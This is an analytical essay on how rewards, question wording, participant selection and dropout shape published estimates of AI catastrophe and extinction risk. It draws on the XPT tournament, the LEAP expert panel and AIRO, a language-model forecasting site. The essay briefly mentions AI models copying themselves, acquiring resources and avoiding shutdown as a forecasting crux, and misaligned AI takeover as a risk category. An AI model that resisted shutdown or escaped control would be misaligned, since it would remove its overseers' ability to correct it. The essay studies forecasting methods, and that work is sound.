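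Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Many experiments never explained the mechanism to participants, and in several the participants could barely predict better than chance. Other studies applied peer-based scores to old forecasts made under ordinary scoring, and found that these scores picked out the same good forecasters. Those results can help an organiser find skilled people, but they don't show how forecasters would behave if their pay depended on agreement.

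Still, to be useful, an intersubjective method only has to work better than asking people without a reward. Karger's first study and the work on low probabilities both suggest that it can, at least when the reference forecasts are good.

### Agreement about AI catastrophe

The best forecast of AI extinction to report depends on whose forecasts the organiser uses as the reference. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but wants only the prize should report 0.38% if the reference group is the XPT's superforecasters, and 3% if it is the tournament's AI experts. Her answer can't help the organiser decide which group is right, because his choice of group determined her answer.

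In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose a practice called shadowing, in which forecasters give their own probability for a distant event and separately predict another team's median. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since 2025, also asks for predictions of other people's answers. If a forecaster predicts the other team's median accurately but gives a very different probability of her own, she at least understands what its members think.

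Karger and colleagues call intersubjective scores "imperfect proxies" and would trust them only where they reduce random variation, reduce bias or help to predict measurable events. For extinction, organisers can check the random variation by seeing whether estimates become more stable and whether separate teams converge. They can also check whether people spent longer on the question, but they can't check for a bias that all the teams share. The 8-fold gap between the median estimates of the XPT's experts and superforecasters is a reason to take that possibility seriously, since at least one of those medians must be far from the best estimate, however closely each group's members agree.

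## Tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested scoring forecasts against those of other forecasters on questions about human extinction. Its organisers also paid for good arguments and for accuracy on questions they could settle, but not for the long-range probabilities that people now quote from the tournament.

### What the XPT paid for

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. A summary by Hadshar swaps the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so they must have been the larger group.

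Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers put superforecasters and experts on the same teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of shorter-range ones. They also explained their reasoning in writing, and together wrote more than five million words.

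The organisers planned to pay each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described the reward criteria in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

| What a participant produced | How the organisers judged it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecasts | A proper scoring rule | Bonuses in 2024 and 2030, from money held in escrow |
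| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say | Closeness to those groups' forecasts | Bonuses |
| Comments and explanations | Teammates' votes | Cash prizes |
| Her own probability for a long-range event | Not judged | None |

Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, while Karger says that the headline figures are unincentivised beliefs. Both descriptions make sense because each participant gave several numbers. The reward depended on participants' predictions of what the two groups would say, while the headline medians come from their own estimates. A participant could therefore predict 3% for the experts and enter 50% as her own view without losing any of the bonus.

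No reward depended on the XPT's forecasts for 2100, so the fact that a reward would lose its value in a catastrophe cannot explain why superforecasters said 0.38%. The forecasts for 2030 may be different. If the 2030 bonuses cover the question on AI extinction by that year, a participant who cared only about money should have answered zero.

### The medians

Hadshar gives these medians, with the ratio between the two groups added.

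| Event and group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| *Ratio* | | *35* | *7* | *6* |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Ratio* | | *200* | *37* | *8* |

Both groups had the same definitions and rewards, so neither the definitions nor the rewards can explain the gap between their estimates. The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts didn't simply give higher estimates for every danger. Karger points out that forecasters can estimate that risk from the historical record, which they can't do for AI.

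The ratio between the groups' estimates shrinks as the deadline gets later, which suggests that they disagree partly about when AI becomes dangerous. A survey after the tournament supports this. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and the experts 2%, a ratio of about nine. Asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070, they gave medians of 1% and 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of little more than two. These ratios are rough, because the follow-up survey defined extinction less precisely and only 23 experts answered the questions that assumed AGI.

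### Why good predictors of opinion gave lower risks

Forecasting Research Institute researchers found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk. The table compares the forecasts of the best-scoring fifth of each group with those of the whole group for AI risk by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe, top fifth | Catastrophe, everyone | Extinction, top fifth | Extinction, everyone |
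|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.82% | 2.13% | 0.088% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 3% | 12% | 0.24% | 3% |

These people may be better forecasters in general, in which case their estimates of AI risk deserve more weight. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. But if general skill led people to lower estimates of risk, participants who did well on the XPT's short-range questions should have given lower estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk.

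The other reading is that the top scorers simply knew where most participants stood. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. If superforecasters had a general talent for judging what people think, it should have helped them predict the experts too. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

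Worried participants could also score low because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the organisers score predictions by their squared distance from the two medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%. A participant who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects everyone to agree misses by 0.28 and 2.9 percentage points. One who puts it at 30% and makes the same assumption misses by about 30 and 27 points, so her penalty is about 190 times as large. The second participant looks like a much worse judge of opinion, though both made the same mistake. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts.

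This habit can't be the whole explanation. The best-scoring experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, far below the expert median of 3%, so they must have known that most of their colleagues disagreed with them. Knowledge of the majority's views fits the evidence better than general skill does. But there were only five top scorers, and giving them extra weight would cut the experts' estimate of catastrophe from 12% to 3%.

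### Why prizes for persuasion moved few minds

Before participants saw one another's forecasts, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had fallen by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Because the superforecasters' median also fell slightly, the change looks more like a general downward drift than a compromise between the groups. Karger distrusts the statistical significance of the change because participants who argue with one another for months do not give independent forecasts. News about AI safety and the experts' higher dropout rate may also have affected the results.

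The cash went to the people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. A superforecaster who read a strong argument and moved from 0.4% to 3% earned no more than if she had ignored it. On a question that resolves next month, a proper scoring rule penalizes forecasters who ignore a good argument, but nobody scored these estimates. The bonus for predicting other people's views rewarded her for understanding what the experts believed, which she could do without agreeing with them.

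Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation that fits these incentives. They find lasting disagreement less puzzling if participants were trying to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that an outcome would embarrass them, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. They support this explanation by reporting that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

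The format didn't help participants resolve their disagreements. In comments on the institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger describes exchanges that stalled after an expert cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

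There was also little evidence coming that could settle the argument. Morris, writing with the institute, explains that the two groups often gave similar answers to the short-range questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. If both groups make the same predictions for 2030, the results won't show which group is right about 2100.

The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks.

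### A closer look at the disagreement

The stalemate may have arisen because participants had spread their time over too many subjects. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given low estimates in the XPT. People in the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the concerned participants.

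For about eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online, joined video calls with outside experts and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 30.

The concerned group and the sceptics forecast existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction. According to Karger, their median estimates for 2100 were 25% and 0.1% at the start. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results gives 20% and 0.12%, still a ratio of about 170. The useful result is that extensive discussion did little to close the gap. The size of the gap doesn't show how divided opinion is in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

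The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. They rejected the first, that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments, because by the end participants could largely explain what the other side thought. The second was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. They tested this by looking for cruxes, short-range questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long run. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was and said what they would believe about AI risk if it happened.

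One crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected it to raise their estimate by 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points. The best single crux would close only about one point of the 25-point gap on average.

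A larger shift is still possible. The researchers asked about one crux at a time because 30 questions can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Several surprises in the same direction might change minds more than any one of them would. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react.

Karger finds more support for the other two explanations. One is that the groups have different long-run expectations. The other is that they disagree about matters beyond AI, such as how fragile societies are or how well governments respond to danger. In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

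The two sides gave surprisingly similar forecasts on some questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in human wellbeing.

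If the sceptics had spread that 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, they would have given about 2.3% by 2100. Their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date was 0.12%. The two categories are not identical, but the sceptics evidently expect most of the danger to come after this century. Like the XPT's ratios, this suggests that much of the disagreement over the size of the risk is about timing.

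### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT was a single event with 30 AI experts. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The organisers also put the same questions to superforecasters and the public. They plan to continue for three years, repeating some questions to see how opinions change. The first repeat, in the eighth wave, was about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

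Many LEAP questions concern things the organisers can check within a few years, such as benchmark scores, and they score at least some answers by squared error, which lets them reward accuracy. They can't do this for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, and the institute's summary of the ninth wave mentions no reward for those forecasts. LEAP's catastrophe figures, like the XPT's, are best read as estimates that no payment raised or lowered.

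Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates of AI catastrophe from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Catastrophe again means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave estimates for the world they expected and for worlds in which AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. Slow progress means that AI becomes a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

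| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 is about 12 times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before then.

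The experts' estimate for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. The two projects recruited different people, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried. To tell whether experts have changed their minds, researchers will need to question the same panel repeatedly.

The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. So the superforecasters' low estimates in the XPT don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless. The threshold for harm matters just as much in the MIT and University of Queensland survey, where experts gave high probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic (University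 of Queensland, 2026).

### When a share of the panel became a probability

How worried LEAP's experts are depends a lot on whether they expect rapid progress. The organisers asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world. The average answer was 23%, but the panel's 2025 report described this as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario by 2030.

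A panellist scored by squared error does best by answering with the share she expects on average. That share depends on how likely she thinks rapid progress is and how well she thinks her colleagues will recognise it. Three panellists in the table have very different beliefs but should all answer 23%.

| Her probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Her best answer |
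|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 65% | 5% | 23% |

For the second panellist, the calculation is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 4% + 19% = 23%. Reporting her 23% as a probability would overstate her belief more than fourfold. If the organisers scored answers by absolute error instead of squared error, the best answers would change to 0%, 20% and 5%, even with the same beliefs.

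After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its online introduction to the panel. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction changed only the description of the data. At least one superforecaster had misread the question as asking for a probability, and others probably did the same, so the 23% may mix answers to two different questions.

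The organisers chose the awkward wording so that they could score the predictions. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but the organisers can still count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more reliable than one person's. A panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still usefully predict what everyone else would say. Karger added that the error did not affect the report's main findings, which rest on other questions as well.

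As in shadowing, the organisers could ask each panellist for both her own probability of rapid progress, which would not be scored, and her prediction of the panel's vote, which would be scored in 2030. They could also ask how she thinks her colleagues would vote if progress really were rapid. Her answer would show how much she trusts them to recognise it.

### Asking language models instead

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website launched in September 2026 that regularly updates probabilities for various disasters. The probabilities come from four leading language models, not human forecasters. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, from Anthropic. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

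The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A few months earlier, LEAP's experts had estimated 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two estimates must have been roughly 4.5% or higher, well above Opus 5's.

The models also estimated a higher risk when they assumed faster AI progress. Each model predicted how the best AI system would score on a general index of capabilities six months later. When it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its forecast, its probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42.

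The institute argues that these numbers should be taken seriously because in July 2026 a model reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. That is strong evidence of skill on questions that resolve. It is much less certain that this skill extends to forecasting catastrophe, because short-range accuracy in the XPT had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-range risk.

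Several of the incentive problems with human forecasters don't arise when AI models make the forecasts. Nobody pays the models, so no reward can lose its value after a catastrophe or arrive decades late. They have no money to tie up in a bet, and they can work through hundreds of questions without getting bored.

But a language model's answers also depend on the rewards used to train it. Suppose a developer has a model predict events, scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule and adjusts the model to score better. As with human track records, every settled question about extinction has the answer "no", so on those questions the training rewards a forecast of zero. This could also lower the model's forecasts on other questions about disasters. AIRO's estimates are higher than the human experts', so if training does lower them, something else must outweigh that effect.

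The models also learn from published estimates of AI risk. AIRO's medians for the three dates are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%, close to the XPT AI experts' 0.35%, 5% and 12%. This may be a coincidence, but if the models learned from the experts' figures, their estimates also reflect whatever led people to publish those figures, and the agreement is not independent support for the experts.

Developers also commonly train models to give answers that human raters prefer. A rater has no way of knowing which estimate is right, and may prefer a cautious middling number to an alarming or dismissive one. The companies also have a commercial and political interest in the answers their models give about the danger of AI, and two companies made all four of AIRO's models. These preferences and interests could bias the models' estimates even if nobody intended it.

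Researchers with access to a model at different stages of its training could test whether raters' preferences affect its estimates of catastrophe. They could ask it the same questions before and after the developer trains it on human ratings. If its estimates of catastrophe moved a lot while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, the change would probably reflect the raters' preferences rather than better forecasting.

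## Effects of wording and of who answers

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on people, asking them about AI catastrophe before and after changing only their reward. The published estimates come from methods that differ in several ways at once.

| Method | Date | Who answered | Reward tied to the figure | Outcome | Deadline | Median or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
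| Same survey, naming loss of control as the cause | 2023 | 661 AI researchers | None | Same | None | 10% |
| XPT | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | None | AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT | 2022 | 29 AI experts | None | AI extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT's public survey, in percentages | By 2023 | College graduates | None reported | AI extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| Follow-up to that survey, in odds | By 2023 | People from the same sample | None reported | AI extinction | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
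| Metaculus | October 2025 | 76 users | Points | AI reduces population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% |
| Manifold | June 2026 | 814 traders | Play money | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% |
| XPT | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | None | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT | 2022 | 30 AI experts | None | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP | June 2026 | Expert panel | None reported | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5% |
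| AIRO | September 2026 | Four language models | None | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% |

Real-money markets are missing because neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to offer a contract on these outcomes.

A few pairs of rows differ in only one respect. AI Impacts assigned its question versions at random, so the doubling from 5% to 10% comes from the wording. The two XPT groups answered the same question under the same rules, but their medians for extinction differ eightfold. Within each XPT group, the median for catastrophe is four to six times the median for extinction. The gap between outcomes is larger in LEAP, for which the Forecasting Research Institute reports expert medians for 2050 of 2% for an AI catastrophe and 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

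No two rows differ only in the reward. Metaculus and the XPT come closest. Both set the threshold at 5,000 survivors and the deadline at 2100, but their forecasts came from different people and were made three years apart. The Metaculus figure falls between those of the XPT's two groups.

The order of the estimates doesn't suggest that lost rewards are the main cause of the spread either. If they were, estimates of extinction should be lowest where people compete for points or mana, which they could never collect if humanity went extinct. But among the estimates given in percentages, the lowest came from superforecasters who had no reward at stake, and the highest came from Manifold, where people bet mana.

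### Percentages or odds

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

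| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Both XPT groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's figure for all causes combined. People may associate percentages with elections and weather forecasts, where most of the numbers are large, and "1 in X" odds with lotteries.

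The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Perhaps people had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of how large any of them is.

The organisers introduced the odds format and the examples of rare events together, so it is unknown which had the larger effect. Forecasters discussing the result online proposed testing them separately. One group would see the examples of rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in odds after seeing examples of ordinary events, such as a die landing on five.

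An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it would be smaller in the tournament itself, because most experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but no published study has tested it. Even a far smaller effect could matter. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The effect might also explain some of the roughly eightfold gap between the groups, if percentages inflate experts' answers more than superforecasters'. The shift in the public's answers was far larger than that gap, at more than 250,000-fold.

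Wording can change experts' answers too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an AI Impacts result in which replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median date for full automation by 69 years. It also objects that LEAP's slowest scenario for 2030 already assumes a lot of progress, which could lead panellists to expect more. A LEAP researcher replied that some panellists thought the world had already reached that scenario. The researcher thought the odds experiment showed a problem with measuring tiny probabilities more than with phrasing, and said the team was testing LEAP for both.

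### How incentives compare

No incentive experiment seems to have produced a shift anywhere near 750,000-fold. In the charity study that Lehmann cites, which found one of the larger effects, stated and real donations differed by less than a factor of two. On Metaculus, the possibility of early resolution raised fitted forecasts by 3.5 percentage points. In Karger's first study of reciprocal scoring, the median forecasts of new COVID-19 cases in India differed by about 4% between the three reward conditions.

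The comparison is a little unfair because those experiments dealt with quantities that people can picture, and none involved an event as improbable or remote as extinction. In theory, incentives could have just as large an effect, since a forecaster who cared only about money would divide her odds of extinction by more than a million. But that forecaster is hypothetical, while the odds experiment measured how real people answered.

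### Who joins

The XPT's organisers recruited partly through a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), which asked anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people responded, and the organisers chose 80 experts based on their backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

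People who think a danger is serious are more likely to choose a career studying it. They may also have learned things that others haven't, so their higher estimates could reflect selection, knowledge or both. An extreme case is a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for those who work on existential risk. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25%.

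Users of a forecasting platform choose which questions to answer. This may help explain why the Metaculus figure for AI alone is higher than the site's figure for extinction from all causes. Far fewer people had answered the AI question, and they may have been unusually worried about AI. Selection works differently in markets. A trader who thinks the price is about right has no reason to buy or sell, so most people who trade disagree with the price.

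Rewards also affect who takes part. A cash prize might attract professional forecasters who would ignore an unpaid survey, and their answers could change the median even if the prize did not change any individual's answer. When two methods give different figures, part of the difference may therefore come from whom the incentives attracted.

### Who stays

During the XPT, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One participant who stayed gave several reasons, including a promise to take part and payment for performing well and continuing. Another became less involved as the work increased and their interest faded.

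Dropout has little effect on a median if people leave at random, but it can shift the median a lot if their views affect whether they leave. Suppose 100 experts have estimates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 100%, which is roughly how the XPT's AI experts answered the question about extinction by 2100. Their median is 3.2%. Suppose 51 then leave, and those with estimates above the median are twice as likely to leave as those below, so the upper half loses 34 people and the lower half loses 17. The median of the remaining 49 is 1.3%, which was about the 37th-lowest estimate in the original group.

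| Who is more likely to leave | Median if 19% leave | Median if 51% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Upper half, by a factor of two | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Lower half, by a factor of two | 4.1% | 7.7% |

The published XPT medians probably avoid most of this distortion. They include 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI experts, so the organisers evidently kept the last forecasts of people who left. Those forecasts may still be out of date, because those people missed some of the arguments. The experts were much more likely to leave, so this probably affected their median more than the superforecasters'.

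### The same rewards and an eightfold gap

The XPT partly controls for incentives because its two groups faced the same payment scheme. Their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction still differed eightfold.

People within each group also disagreed widely. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and ten participants entered zero on each of four extinction questions in the tournament, and at least two thirds of them were superforecasters. LEAP's participants also disagree widely, even though they all forecast under the same rules. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to differences between people, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

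The same payment may not give everyone the same incentive. A superforecaster's reputation comes from being accurate about ordinary events, and she might fear that a high estimate of AI catastrophe would look naive to other forecasters. An AI safety researcher's colleagues might think a low estimate naive, and her funding may depend on people taking the danger seriously. If both groups believed the probability was about 1.1%, the superforecasters would have had to report roughly a third of that figure, and the experts nearly three times it, to produce the published medians.

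Some evidence fits this explanation. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Specialists in both fields gave much higher estimates than superforecasters did for the danger they study. We would expect this if they had a professional interest in the danger's importance, but also if worried people had chosen to study it, or if studying it had given them good reasons to worry.

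Other evidence counts against social pressure as the explanation for the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The gap existed before participants saw one another's forecasts, so pressure from teammates can't have created it. Many participants were also anonymous to their teammates, so they had less to gain by impressing anyone. Superforecasters also don't seem to avoid alarming numbers in general. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with the experts' 20%.

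Forecasters with a reputation for accuracy don't always give low estimates of AI risk. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened first. A takeover might not kill everyone, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's. Still, these forecasters gave a high number even though they had reputations to protect. Differences in reputation may explain some of the eightfold gap, but probably less of it than differences in what the two groups believed.

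### An experiment that would isolate incentives

To measure the effect of incentives, researchers would have to recruit all participants on the same terms and only then randomly assign them to different rewards. Everyone would get the same question, background material, deadline and answer format. The researchers would need to randomize superforecasters and AI experts separately to see whether a reward affects the two groups differently.

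Participants would first give private estimates for a flat fee, then answer again in one of four groups. The first group would answer on the same terms. The second would be told that a trust will pay them at the deadline under a proper scoring rule. The third would be told that they will be paid next week based on how close their forecasts are to other people's. The fourth would get the flat fee, but their new estimates would be published under their names. Comparing the fourth group with the first would test the reputational explanation of the XPT gap.

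The researchers should ask about both extinction and a catastrophe that most people would survive. If forecasters are responding to how much a reward would be worth to them after the event, payment at the deadline should lower estimates of extinction more than estimates of the survivable catastrophe. If both estimates fell by the same proportion, that would suggest another cause, such as more careful thought.

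Few people may respond to a payment due in 2100, so the researchers should also test the mechanism on improbable events that resolve within weeks. They could offer every participant the same reward if the event doesn't occur, but pay one group the full reward, another half and a third nothing if it does. Those rules set λ, the relative value of a reward after the event, to 1, 0.5 and 0. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 10% chance and wants only money should report 10%, 5.3% and 0% respectively. The difference between those predictions and what people report would show how much honesty limits the distortion.

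The study would need many participants because people's estimates differ so much. If estimates were as spread out as in the dropout example, a standard calculation gives about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a reward that doubles or halves the typical estimate. By comparison, 29 AI experts answered the XPT's question on extinction. Using each person's first estimate as a baseline would reduce the number needed to about 47 per group, if first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. Detecting an eightfold effect would take about 15 people per group even without the baseline. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to treat answers of zero, which have no logarithm.

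The analysis would need to include participants who leave early. Otherwise, a reward that drove away worried experts would look like one that made experts less worried. Researchers could also test how rewards affect who signs up by advertising different rewards to random halves of a mailing list and comparing the first estimates of those who join.

If half of each group gave percentages and half gave odds, the effects of format and reward could be compared directly. After the XPT, its organisers listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among their research priorities in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, so they already had a reason to test the effect of format.

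## Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Nobody has run an experiment comparing rewards for catastrophe forecasts, but researchers have compared rewards for forecasts of football games, elections and interest rates, where outcomes show whose forecasts were better. Most of those forecasts were about events less than a year away. One study goes back 25 years, but its forecasters had nothing to gain from being right.

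### Real money against play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites' prices for 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. Traders on TradeSports bet real money, about $7,530 per contract on average. Traders on NewsFutures bet play money, and the richest could use it to bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The study used each site's last price before noon on the day of the game, only hours before the result.

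| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites' average price | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.218 |

Both sites were very well calibrated. Their overall accuracy looks less impressive compared with the 0.25 that a forecaster would have scored by saying 50% for every game, but football games are hard to predict. When the researchers entered both sites' prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, the play-money site came 11th and the real-money site 12th.

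The study could have detected a large advantage for either site but not a small one, so the tie doesn't prove that money makes no difference. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. If one site had always had the right probability and the other had always been 3.4 points off, the better site's expected lead would have reached two standard deviations only after more than 3,000 games.

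Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives influence over prices to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, traders can only become rich, and so influential, by predicting well. The result may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because newspapers and television had already done most of the research on football, while somebody would still have to do the research on AI catastrophe. Servan-Schreiber was also the chief executive of NewsFutures, although anyone could check the scores.

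A more recent test supports the same conclusion. Hypermind (2026), which runs play-money markets, reported that it matched Polymarket and Kalshi on calibration and Brier score. Its prices differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, yet its Brier score was only 45.6% better than chance. Nearly all the remaining error must therefore come from cases where its traders couldn't distinguish in advance between events that would happen and those that wouldn't, rather than from miscalibration. Hypermind assessed all three sites with the same method, but their questions may have differed in difficulty.

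### Markets against scored polls

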